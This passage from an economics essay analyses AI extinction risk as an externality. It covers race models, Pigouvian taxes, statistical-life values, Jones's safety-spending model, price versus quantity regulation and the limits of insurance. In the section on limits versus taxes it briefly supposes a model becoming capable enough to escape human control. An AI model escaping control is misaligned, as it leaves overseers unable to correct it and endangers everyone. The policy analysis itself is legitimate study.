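So far the laboratory has been the only source of danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean AI that can do all human mental work at superhuman speed. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the algebra works for companies too. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other player is the follower. The model uses these quantities:

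- V is the value of an AGI that works safely.
- S is the follower's share of that value. It is close to zero if the winner takes nearly everything, and here it is below one half.
- π is the probability that the system is safe. It rises with the time τ spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ measures how quickly the research pays off.
- D is the loss each player suffers if the system is unsafe.
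- I is the cost of deploying, which only the leader pays.

The expected payoffs of the leader (L) and the follower (F) are

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player would rather lead than follow when L is greater than F. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it. What remains is a threshold for deployment that doesn't depend on D:

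V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Suppose I is $10 billion, π is 0.9, S is zero and D is $1 trillion. The threshold is then about $11 billion. If V is $50 billion, the leader expects to lose $65 billion and the follower $100 billion. Each player would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If D were $10 trillion, the leader would expect to lose $965 billion and the follower $1,000 billion, so leading would still be better by $35 billion.

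A player that deployed only when its own expected payoff was positive would wait for a higher value:

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

With these numbers, V_S is about $122 billion. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because competition drives players to deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so. A larger D raises V_S and does not change V_P, so the region widens as the disaster gets worse. The conclusion is correct, but Tan's proof has a sign reversed, since the gap that grows is V_S − V_P. The paper's condition for the region to exist is also wrong. The two thresholds instead imply D > SI / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)], which any positive D satisfies when S is zero.

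D drops out only because Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys a system with the same chance of being safe. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys. With S at zero, the threshold becomes

[I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] / π

This amount is Tan's $11 billion at q = 1, $33 billion at q = 0.8, and the full $122 billion at q = 0. A player therefore counts only the danger that its own restraint would remove. In a 2025 RAND paper that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that mutual restraint can be stable when the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Unlike Tan's players, who are already in the race, theirs choose before it begins.

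A large D can encourage deployment. If a player thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 88 percent, leading reduces its expected loss by $20 billion. This is more than the $10 billion cost, so the player would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing.

Tan also works out when a planner who cared about both players would deploy. The planner adds their payoffs, so the loss counts twice and the threshold rises to [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π, or about $233 billion. But this planner ignores everyone who isn't a player. If D is the loss to one laboratory's 5,000 insiders, and other people's lives count the same, the loss to humanity is 1.64 million times D. In that case, Tan's formula greatly understates how cautious the planner should be.

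### Capital the leader can lose

Tan's proposed remedy adds a cost that only the leader pays. Before deploying, a player would have to hand capital, K, to an independent custodian or put it into a catastrophe bond. (Tan writes K as D_private.) The follower risks no capital, so K doesn't cancel:

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)(D + K) − I

With a posted sum of K, the threshold becomes [I + (1 − π)K] / [(1 − 2S)π]. If K is $100 billion, the threshold doubles from $11 billion to $22 billion. To reach the planner's $233 billion, K would have to be 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, or $2 trillion. Tan accepts that no company or country could post that much, but a smaller sum would still raise the threshold.

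In these formulas, a player loses K only if the system turns out to be unsafe. Tan's text describes a stricter rule, under which a player who deploys without an independent safety certificate loses the capital whether or not anything goes wrong. Because that loss is certain, the threshold becomes (I + K) / [(1 − 2S)π]. Capital of $100 billion then raises the threshold to $122 billion, and $200 billion is enough to reach the planner's figure.

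The timing of the penalty matters most for extinction. If the company owes K only after everyone has died, its owners lose D whether or not they also owe money, because money is then no use to them. K therefore drops out of the leader's payoff, and the threshold returns to $11 billion however large the penalty is. If the company posts the money beforehand but can lose it only through extinction, the only added deterrent is whatever the company could have earned on the money in the meantime.

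Under the stricter version, the owners would lose the money while they were still alive to feel the loss. Somebody would have to test the system before deployment, and a company with a certificate would get its capital back, so the protection would depend on how accurately the certificate reflected the danger. A company might also accept the penalty, since forfeiting $200 billion to win would seem reasonable if V were $1 trillion.

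### Investors, workers and chief executives

Miller, a free-market economist who thinks markets handle most harms tolerably well, compares AI companies with a noisy bakery. The bakery's customers might all prefer a quieter street, but each buys the cheaper loaf because one purchase hardly affects the noise. Similarly, an AI company that slows down expects a competitor to overtake it, and a worker who resigns reduces the danger only to the extent that she was better at the job than her replacement. Everyone involved could foresee extinction and be willing to give up a good deal of money to lower the risk, yet still carry on.

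The same reasoning applies to an investor. If she sells her shares, somebody else will own them, and she will still die if the world ends.

Miller's argument depends partly on how suddenly AI advances. His chapter *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* describes a hypothetical listed firm whose AI becomes the centre of a vast new economy. He later conceded in *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that this analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion sufficiently unlikely. In such an explosion, an AI would go from human level to far beyond it within days. The economist Robin Hanson, who commented on the chapter, considers this very unlikely. If Hanson is right, no single company is likely to win everything or to cause the disaster alone, but each might still add a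 little to a risk borne mostly by others.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument about a researcher at OpenAI. If she resigns, the company or its competitors will probably destroy the world anyway, and if she stays, she earns a very large salary first. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, think this sort of explanation is somewhat overdone.

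A reader of Miller's essay accepted the argument for workers but not for chief executives. A chief executive can redirect the company's money, so the reader asked why one who believed the danger was near and wanted to live would keep building. Suppose he sees a 10 percent chance that his system would kill everyone, and an 80 percent chance that a competitor would release an equally dangerous one if he stopped. Stopping would cut his own chance of dying by two percentage points. A rich man with decades to live might well stop for that, so the objection has some force. But if he is 99 percent sure about the competitor, stopping cuts his risk by only a tenth of a point. His board might also replace him if he stopped, or he might believe his own system is the safer one. So a chief executive who keeps building may still believe in the danger.

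Barnett thinks companies race because they disagree about how much growth is worth and how fast the risk rises. If that were the whole explanation, better information would fix the problem, but a fully informed laboratory with 5,000 insiders would still skip the $2 billion of testing at a one-in-a-million risk. When a company asks for limits on all companies at once, as Amodei did when he called for common safety standards, that is some evidence for the externality explanation. A company already content with its own balance of risk and growth would have less reason to want such limits, unless it hoped to hold back its competitors.

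### When a shared harm is still external

If a failed release could kill only the laboratory's 5,000 insiders, and all of them had agreed to it, there would be no externality. If it could also kill the other 8.2 billion people, the harm would be 1.64 million times larger, but the insiders' own loss would be the same, so they would have no more selfish reason to be careful. The harm to everybody else is external even though the insiders would die too, just as a factory's smoke is an externality for the neighbours even if the owner breathes it himself.

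Competition makes it harder to say who causes the externality. If a rival were certain to deploy an equally dangerous system, the nurse's risk would be the same whether or not the laboratory deployed. On Buchanan and Stubblebine's formula, neither company's decision alone would then affect her. But she would be safe if both held back, so the two companies together impose the whole risk on her. Assessing them separately would lead to the absurd conclusion that neither had harmed her.

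In practice, a laboratory can rarely be certain what its rival will do. If there is an 80 percent chance that the rival deploys and a 10 percent chance that either system kills everyone, the laboratory adds two percentage points to the risk by deploying. That is 164 million expected deaths, 100 of them inside the firm.

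## Damage that is not marginal, and the price a tax would set

Pigou proposed taxing firms for the costs they impose on others. A tax that rose with the danger would give an AI laboratory's owners a reason to reduce that danger even if they cared only about profit. But economists worked out how to set the rate for harms that grow gradually, like smoke, not for a loss as sudden and total as extinction.

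### A tax equal to marginal damage

Let q be the amount of a risky activity that a firm chooses, such as the hours of use it sells of an AI model. Write B(q) for the firm's profit and D(q) for the damage to everybody else. An untaxed firm expands until one more unit adds nothing to its profit, which is where B′(q) = 0. Everyone together, the firm included, does best at the level q* that makes B(q) − D(q) as large as possible, and there

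B′(q*) = D′(q*)

D′ is the marginal damage, the harm added by one more small unit. If the government charges t per unit, the firm keeps B(q) − tq and produces until B′(q) = t. A charge of D′(q*), called the Pigouvian price, therefore leads the firm to choose q*. For the nail factory, this price would be £5 a crate, since every crate does the same harm.

Suppose instead that, when the firm is producing q units, another unit is worth 100 − 2q dollars to it and does 3q dollars of damage. The untaxed firm sells 50 units, earns $2,500 and does $3,750 of damage. The best level is 20 units, which the firm would choose under a tax of $60 a unit. It then earns $1,600 before tax and does $600 of damage. The government collects $1,200, twice the damage, because the tax charges for every unit at the rate of the last and most harmful one. A regulator who measured marginal damage at the untaxed level would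 get $150, and a tax that high would shut the firm down. The right rate depends on marginal damage at the best level of activity, which nobody has observed yet.

For a catastrophe, expected damage is a probability p(q) times the value L of what people would lose, so the price is p′(q*) × L. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, agree that a corrective tax should approximate the marginal external cost, and they consider the capability, probability and expected harm of frontier AI inherently speculative. L looks easier to estimate than p′(q*), because governments routinely put monetary values on lives.

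### The value of a statistical life

If 10,000 people would pay an average of $1,000 each to cut their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, the group would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death. The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death divided by the size of the cut. It doesn't measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

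Let a person have wealth w and a chance p of dying, and count death as zero, so that her expected utility is (1 − p)u(w). A small rise in p costs her u(w) for each unit of risk, and an extra dollar gains her (1 − p)u′(w). The money that would just offset a little more risk is therefore

dw/dp = u(w) / [(1 − p)u′(w)]

When p is small, this is close to u(w)/u′(w), the value of being alive divided by the value of an extra dollar. It is larger for richer people because an extra dollar matters less to them.

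US policymakers value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same figure. If an AI release raises the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, each of the 340 million residents of the United States faces an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of death, valued at $10,000. That adds up to 340,000 expected deaths and $3.4 trillion, which is about 11 percent of a year's American GDP and several times the annual sales of any company in the world.

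The sum leaves out 7.9 billion other people. At a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of death, the rate assumed earlier for the average person, they would add $7.9 trillion. The nurse in Accra counts for less than an American in this calculation only because she has less money to pay with, and her income doesn't show how much she wants to live.

### Why multiplying up fails

A person whose life has a statistical value of $10 million would pay $10,000 to remove a 0.1 percent risk. Ten times the risk should then be worth ten times as much, and certain death $10 million. But hardly anyone has $10 million. Take someone with $2 million to spend over the rest of her life and a common degree of risk aversion (utility of 3 − 1/c, with c in millions of dollars, which gives her a statistical life worth exactly $10 million). If she can remove a risk r by paying m, the most she will pay leaves her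 with

2 − m = 1 / (0.5 + 2.5r)

| Risk of death removed | Multiplying up | What she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $10,000 | $9,950 |
| 1 percent | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| 10 percent | $1 million | $667,000 |
| 50 percent | $5 million | $1.43 million |
| 100 percent | $10 million | $1.67 million |

Multiplying works well for 0.1 percent and is badly wrong by 50 percent. What she would pay can never exceed what she has. (What she would demand to accept the risk has no such ceiling, which raises a separate problem.)

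Another difficulty arises only when everybody faces the risk together. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small trades, such as a slightly higher wage for a slightly more dangerous job, which leave house prices, interest rates and other people's incomes unchanged. If 340 million Americans each tried to raise $95,000 to remove a 1 percent risk, they would need $32 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. They would have to sell houses and shares, and the only buyers would be other people trying to sell theirs. Nearly all prices would change, including the rate at which people trade money for safety. With the utility function above, people who gave up a sixth of their consumption would value their lives about 30 percent less in dollars. A tax rate based on the old prices would then be wrong, and a regulator could not find the new prices by looking at the market.

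### Jones's model of spending on safety

Jones asks how much a country should spend to reduce extinction risk, assuming that somebody will build advanced AI. This is a different question from what the tax rate should be, but both require a value for each percentage point of risk. Jones's method also handles large sums better than plain multiplication, because it accounts for consumption becoming more valuable as people give it up.

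Jones treats the country as one representative person with income y, who spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of a period of T years AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or does not. She chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it for the wait. At the best x,

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

so the last dollar of safety costs as much in consumption forgone as the risk it removes is worth. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

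s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage fall in risk from 1 percent more spending, δ is the risk, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Jones's cautious figures are 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for v ($10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000), and they give 1.8 percent.

For a fuller estimate he assumes that risk falls with spending along the curve

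δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending on safety is δ₀, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α determines how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and half of it is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The baseline also has the danger coming after ten years and gives no weight to people not yet born. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

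| Change from Jones's baseline | His optimum, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Some weight on future people | 29.5 |

He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain figures at random, with the risk ranging from zero to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Jones kept the same calibration and results when he presented the paper in August 2025. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), he put the minimum at 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion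 a year.

The baseline figure fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or roughly $135,000 a person. It lowers the chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones himself values removing all the removable risk at only 60 percent of one year's GDP. The cause seems to be that his equation counts the consumption given up in a single year on the cost side but ten years of spending on the benefit side. If both sides count ten years, even the first dollar isn't worth spending in the baseline, so optimal spending is zero. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP is then optimal at an extinction risk of 10 percent, and 8.3 percent is optimal at a risk of 5 percent. The share of simulations in which optimal spending exceeds 1 percent of GDP would also fall.

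The broader case for spending still holds, because the baseline is pessimistic in assuming that $31 trillion would remove only a quarter of the risk. The first few billion dollars would surely go to more productive work. In his August presentation, Jones said that spending $100 billion a year is straightforward to justify. Ten years of that would cost $1 trillion, which would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points, counting only American lives at $10 million each. Nobody knows whether it would lower the risk that much. The case for spending depends far more on η than on the value of life. Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude that, for catastrophes in general, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending without any appeal to future generations.

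In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should invest heavily but doubts that people value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. She compares AI with asteroids, estimating that American work on deflecting them, at a generous $3 billion, lowered the ten-year chance of an impact that wipes out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,100 expected lives at a cost of about $0.75 million each, a tenth of what Jones's method implies. Yet most Americans support asteroid defence. Perhaps people care less about extinction than the sum suggests, or perhaps they find tiny probabilities hard to judge. A third explanation, the free-riding between countries that Leigh described, fits the subject better. Low spending would then be a result of the externality and poor evidence of what safety is worth.

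Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raises another objection in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk affect how companies develop AI, so a safety budget is hard to separate from a decision to build more slowly. In that case a share of GDP is the wrong unit, and the relevant cost is the progress people forgo.

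### Losses without a ceiling

Jones assumes that δ₀ is a known number. Martin Weitzman's "On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change" (2009) examines the case where nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are. Its central result became known as the dismal theorem.

Suppose a society is deciding how much to set aside for a future in which consumption might fall to a half of today's level, a quarter, an eighth, and so on. With the usual degree of risk aversion, an extra dollar is worth four times as much each time consumption halves. To find the value of setting a dollar aside, we multiply the probability of each outcome by what the dollar would be worth in it, then add up the results. If each halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, the terms shrink and the sum is finite, but if each is half as likely, the terms double and the sum is infinite.

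If the width of a bell curve is known, its probabilities eventually shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite. But people have to estimate the width from limited data, and for an unprecedented event they have almost none. Weitzman showed that once the estimate allows for every width consistent with the data, the tail of the curve becomes so fat that the sum is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up nearly all its present consumption for a little more security. Weitzman did not recommend that, but concluded that any finite answer depends heavily on where the analyst cuts off the tail, and therefore on a judgement about how bad the end of civilisation would be.

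William Nordhaus replied in "An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem" (2009) that the result needs two special assumptions together, a fat tail and a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, the sum is finite. He added that a society that thought this way would pay any amount to avoid the slightest chance of a fatal asteroid, which no society does. Chevalier's figure of $0.75 million a life supports his point.

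Nordhaus's floor matters greatly for extinction. In Jones's model death counts as zero and life has a finite value, so the loss of all 340 million Americans costs at most $3,400 trillion, or about 110 years of GDP. The loss becomes infinite only for survivors whose consumption falls towards zero, so the same utility function makes a miserable survival worse than extinction. Few people would accept that, which suggests that the theorem's infinite loss comes more from a flaw in a convenient formula than from the nature of catastrophes.

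Weitzman's warning about the tail still applies if expected damage is finite. The highest answers in the AI Impacts survey were far above the median, and the expected damage depends on how much weight they deserve. Lashkari suggests considering a planner who dislikes ambiguity and picks the policy that does best under the worst probability she considers plausible. If her range is 1 to 25 percent, she acts as if the probability were 25 percent. Her Pigouvian price would then be 25 times the price based on the 1 percent estimate.

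### Several catastrophes at once

Even a correct value for one catastrophe cannot simply be added to a list of values for others. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed this in "Averting Catastrophes" (2015), which considers a society facing several independent disasters. Each disaster would destroy part of the society's consumption, and each can be prevented at a price.

Suppose people would permanently give up at most 50 percent of consumption to prevent a plague, and the same to prevent a climate disaster. Preventing each costs 40 percent. Each project passes a cost-benefit test alone, but in Martin and Pindyck's model society should prevent only one, because the benefits add while the costs multiply. With the risk aversion used above, preventing either disaster adds 1 to an index of benefits that starts at 1, and paying for it leaves 0.6 of consumption. Multiplying the index by the share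 of consumption left gives 1 for doing nothing, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for preventing one disaster, and 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.08 for preventing both. Once the plague is prevented, people would give up only 33 percent to prevent the climate disaster. They are poorer after paying for the first project, and the future they are protecting is already less frightening.

Extinction can have the opposite effect. If nuclear war had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, removing an AI risk would be worth only half as much, because everyone it saved would still have a 50 percent chance of dying. Making nuclear war less likely would then raise the value of AI safety. Jones leaves out other dangers on the ground that they are small, which is defensible for asteroids. Leaving out a second laboratory that also endangers everyone is harder to defend, because the correct tax on each laboratory depends on what the other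 does.

### Damage that stops rising

The difficulties so far have all concerned the size of L, but David Starrett's "Fundamental Nonconvexities in the Theory of Externalities" (1972) concerns the shape of the damage curve. Usually each additional unit of pollution does more harm than the last. But once a victim has lost everything, more pollution does him no further harm.

Suppose a factory dumps waste in a river, and a fishery downstream earns $100 a day.

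| Tonne of waste | Factory's gain | Fishery's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $35 | $10 |
| 2nd | $28 | $20 |
| 3rd | $21 | $30 |
| 4th | $14 | $40 |
| 5th | $7 | $0 |

Four tonnes of waste kill all the fish. The best outcome is two tonnes, which leaves the two businesses together $33 better off than with no waste. A tax of $25 a tonne keeps the factory at two tonnes, because the third would bring it only $21. But if the factory already dumps five tonnes when the regulator arrives, the last tonne does no damage, so the regulator sets the tax at zero and the factory carries on. This outcome is also stable because nobody has a reason to change, although it leaves the two businesses together only $5 better off than with no waste.

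A tax fixed at $25 from the start would bring the factory back from five tonnes to two. The regulator's mistake is to base the rate on the river's present state. Examining the last tonne more closely would not prevent this, because the choice between the two resting points depends on total gains and losses. If the factory could dump another 20 tonnes at a gain of $7 each, killing the fishery would be efficient, even though the gain and damage from the second tonne would be the same.

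Starrett also concluded that creating Arrow's missing market would not restore efficiency here. If the fishery owned the river and could sell permits to pollute, then at any price above zero it would do best to close down and sell an unlimited number, since more waste would then cost it nothing. At a price of zero it would sell none, while the factory would want five, so no price would make supply equal demand.

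Extinction poses the same problem as the fishery, except that the loss is everything anyone has. Suppose each careless release of a powerful model carries a separate 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The first release adds 10 percentage points to the total risk. The tenth adds only 3.9, because there is a good chance that one of the first nine has already doomed everyone, and the fiftieth adds 0.06. A tax on marginal damage would therefore charge the fiftieth laboratory almost nothing, even though fifty releases together carry a 99.5 percent chance of killing everyone. This would happen even if every laboratory calculated its own added risk correctly, so a regulator has to compare whole courses of action, such as fifty releases against none.

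### When a limit beats a price

If a price is hard to set, a government could instead limit the quantity directly, for example by capping the computing power in a training run or forbidding the release of models that fail a test. With perfect information, the two methods give the same result. In the earlier example, a tax of $60 and a limit of 20 units both lead to 20 units. Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974) shows which method is better when the regulator misjudges the firm's gains.

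Let the firm's marginal profit fall by b dollars with each unit, and let marginal damage rise by d dollars. Let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about marginal profit. The expected advantage of a tax over a limit is then

σ²(b − d) / 2b²

In the example b is 2 and d is 3, so the limit is better. Suppose the first unit is worth $120 to the firm, $20 more than the regulator thought. The best level is then 24 units, but the firm stays at 20 under the limit and expands to 30 under the $60 tax. Being 4 units too low under the limit wastes $40, while being 6 units too high under the tax wastes $90. If marginal damage rose by only $1 a unit instead of $3, the tax would be better.

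A tax fixes what the last unit of activity costs the firm but leaves the amount of activity uncertain. A limit does the reverse. If a little too much activity does only a little more harm, it makes sense to use a tax and let firms decide how much to do. If damage rises sharply past some threshold, as it might when a model becomes capable enough to escape human control, a limit is better, because a regulator's mistake about the firm's profits cannot push activity past the threshold. Faivre and Cen raise the same worry, that firms may treat a tax as a fee and carry on as long as it is profitable.

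The argument for a limit weakens if nobody knows where the threshold lies. If a government is equally unsure about every level of capability, the damage it expects rises smoothly, and a price does reasonably well in that case. Weitzman's formula uses the slopes near the optimum, so it cannot be used to detect Starrett's second resting point. Near that point marginal damage is falling and d is negative, so the formula would favour a tax even though the world would almost certainly be lost. A limit also has to be enforced against firms with a strong reason to exceed it. But a regulator can ban the release of models that fail a test after judging only whether the danger is acceptable, whereas to set a tax it must also put a dollar value on every level of danger.

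### Benefits the firms do not collect

A charge for danger alone would be too high if the same activity also did good that the firm couldn't charge for. Suppose an hour of use does $60 of expected damage and gives $25 of benefits to people who pay nothing, such as patients who recover because of a drug discovered with the model. The correct net charge is $35. Charging $60 for the danger and paying the firm $25 for the benefit would be better still. The total is the same, but a firm that halved the danger would pay $30 less, whereas under a flat charge of $35 an hour it would save nothing by becoming safer.

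These benefits could be enormous. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the model that Barnett relied on, Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking for that growth. In the simplest version, as Lashkari restates it, each year of AI adds a proportion g to consumption, c, and carries a chance δ of killing everybody. Continuing is worthwhile as long as g × c is greater than δ × u/u′, that is, until the value of being alive, u/u′, reaches g/δ times consumption. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, it is worth stopping once the value of being alive reaches ten times consumption, compared with about six times today.

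The acceptable risk then depends on how quickly the ratio rises. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the ratio takes 40 years to rise from six to ten. By then consumption is 55 times higher, and there is a 33 percent chance that everyone has died. Jones reports that a society with these preferences would accept that risk. If people are somewhat more risk averse, extra consumption soon adds little to an already comfortable life, and the acceptable risk falls to 2 percent or less.

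The result changes again if AI cures diseases. Jones finds that even a quite risk-averse society would accept a 25 percent chance of extinction if AI cut death rates in half. To someone who cares only about her own survival, dying in an AI catastrophe is no worse than dying of cancer, so only her total chance of dying matters. Jones's finding depends on treating extinction as eight billion separate deaths, an assumption Chevalier and Lashkari question, and on giving no weight to future people.

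Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They consider a planner acting for humanity who can develop AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. They find that she would pay a great deal to reduce extinction risk, and would often prefer not to build the AI if she could not eliminate that risk. The gains can outweigh the risk only if wellbeing can rise without limit as people grow richer, and even then she would pay a great deal for safety. Their disagreement with Jones's logarithmic case is therefore largely about how much better off a person with 55 times today's income would be. People have no experience of such incomes, so present-day choices provide little evidence on this question.

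AI's benefits are a reason to choose carefully what to tax. Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, so an AI company that paid the full cost of its danger and received nothing for the good it did might develop too little. But the choice is rarely between AI and no AI. A tax that persuaded a laboratory to spend six more months on testing would delay the benefits by six months and might prevent a catastrophe. Jones finds large risks acceptable in exchange for all of the growth and cures, but that does not justify taking the same risks to get them six months sooner.

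### What a tax could fall on

The ideal tax base would be the risk itself, but it cannot be measured directly. Faivre and Cen say a tax base must be something that records can verify and the taxpayer can reduce, and that it should be as close as possible to the harm. They consider several proxies for AI risk.

One option is a charge on tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so the amount owed would rise with use. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model would pay nothing until it sold access, and could avoid some of the tax by using the model internally. A charge on purchases of data-centre computing would also cover training, but it would tax weather forecasting as heavily as an attempt at superhuman AI. Profits are simple to tax through existing systems, but a careful company and a reckless one with the same profit would pay the same. Legislators' actions so far are even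 less connected to extinction risk. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would require large AI companies to make a one-time payment in shares to start a public fund.

Faivre and Cen favour a tax close to the user when the harm comes from each use, and one close to the model's production when the harm cannot be undone once the model is available. Most of the extinction scenarios are of the second kind, which suggests taxing computing power. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and spend the money on safety research.

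Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 100,000 chips, and its release adds one in a million to the yearly risk of extinction. If that added risk is valued at a dollar a person, the damage is $8.2 billion a year, or $82,000 a chip. If the true risk is one in 100 million, the correct charge is $820 a chip, and if it is one in 10,000, the charge is $8.2 million. Experts disagree by more than that about the danger of the most advanced systems. A chip tax also discourages safety testing, because a laboratory that ran six extra months of tests would use more chips and pay more tax. Faivre and Cen discuss credits for firms that meet safety benchmarks. These would help, though a company might then aim to meet the benchmark instead of making its model safer. The more accurately a credit measured danger, the more the tax would depend on the same tests that a limit needs.

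Even a badly set tax would raise money, which can improve the tests. In the 2026 financial year Congress gave at least $55 million to AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Up to $10 million of that was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, which is at most a ten-thousandth of the $100 billion a year that Jones thinks is easy to justify. Faivre and Cen add that a tax would be easier to pass than other AI legislation, because a tax bill needs only a simple majority in the US Senate, while other bills would usually need 60 votes. Companies might respond by moving their data centres abroad, but the move would not make people living near the old sites any safer from extinction.

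## Harms that no insurer or liable firm can cover

To tax a danger, a regulator must be able to put a price on it. In many trades insurers already do that, with their own money at stake. A haulage firm whose drivers crash a lot pays more for liability cover, so it has a reason to train them, and no official has to estimate the damage from one more lorry. If AI companies had to pay for every harm they caused and insured themselves against the cost, the premium would work as a Pigouvian price. But this requires that someone is willing to sell the insurance and that companies without it stand to lose close to the full harm, and neither condition holds for a large AI catastrophe.

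### What an insurer needs

An insurer that covers 10,000 houses, each worth $300,000 and each with the one-in-300 yearly chance of fire that Leigh mentions, can expect about 33 fires a year. Those fires would cost $10 million, or $1,000 a house. The number usually varies by about six fires either way, so enough money for 51 fires will nearly always cover the losses. To have that much, the insurer needs a reserve of about $530 a house in addition to the premiums. If investors want a 5 percent yearly return on the reserve, that adds $27 to each premium.

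If all the houses are in one dry valley where either every house burns or none does, again with a chance of one in 300, the expected cost is still $1,000 a house. But the insurer must be able to pay $3 billion at once. The investors' 5 percent is now $15,000 a house, and hardly anybody would pay $16,000 a year to insure a $300,000 house against so small a risk.

Insurers look for many independent losses, odds they can estimate, a limit to the worst case and enough capital to meet it. The Berliner framework, a nine-point checklist they have used for more than four decades, adds further conditions, such as whether insurer and customer know the same things. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) cites a 2025 assessment that generative AI in ordinary business already fails three of the nine outright: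 maximum possible loss, frequency of losses and the information gap between insurer and customer. Catastrophic and existential AI risks meet the framework's conditions even less well.

Insurers rely on losses being largely independent, but AI could cause many related losses. Thousands of businesses run the same few AI models, so a flaw in one model reaches every business using it at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but he worries about one faulty model setting off claims everywhere. An engineered pandemic would hit life, health and travel insurers in the same month and sharply reduce the value of the shares and bonds they hold as reserves. Extinction would be a single loss that left no insurers to pay claims.

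With no past AI catastrophes to go by, insurers would depend on experts, whose estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Competition makes this worse because a laboratory will buy from the most optimistic insurer. If five insurers put the yearly chance of a disaster at anything from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the market price will reflect the lowest estimate, a problem economists call the winner's curse. The laboratory also knows more about its own models than any insurer does.

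An insurer can always bound its maximum loss by writing a limit into the policy, but the harm above that limit stays with the victims. In Jones's model, the loss of every American life has a finite value of about 110 years of GDP, which no insurer could cover.

The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, hold a little over $700 billion in capital. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, or 820 million people, paying $100,000 for each death would cost $82 trillion, more than a hundred times what the reinsurers have.

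An AI accident that costs one company $50 million passes most of these tests. Larger harms are harder to cover, but there is no sharp line at which cover becomes impossible.

### The cover that AI companies can buy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, registered in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Nearly a third of its 335-page filing is about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company tells investors that after a catastrophic AI incident no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. It also warns that insurance for some AI liabilities may not be available at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, which quotes both warnings.

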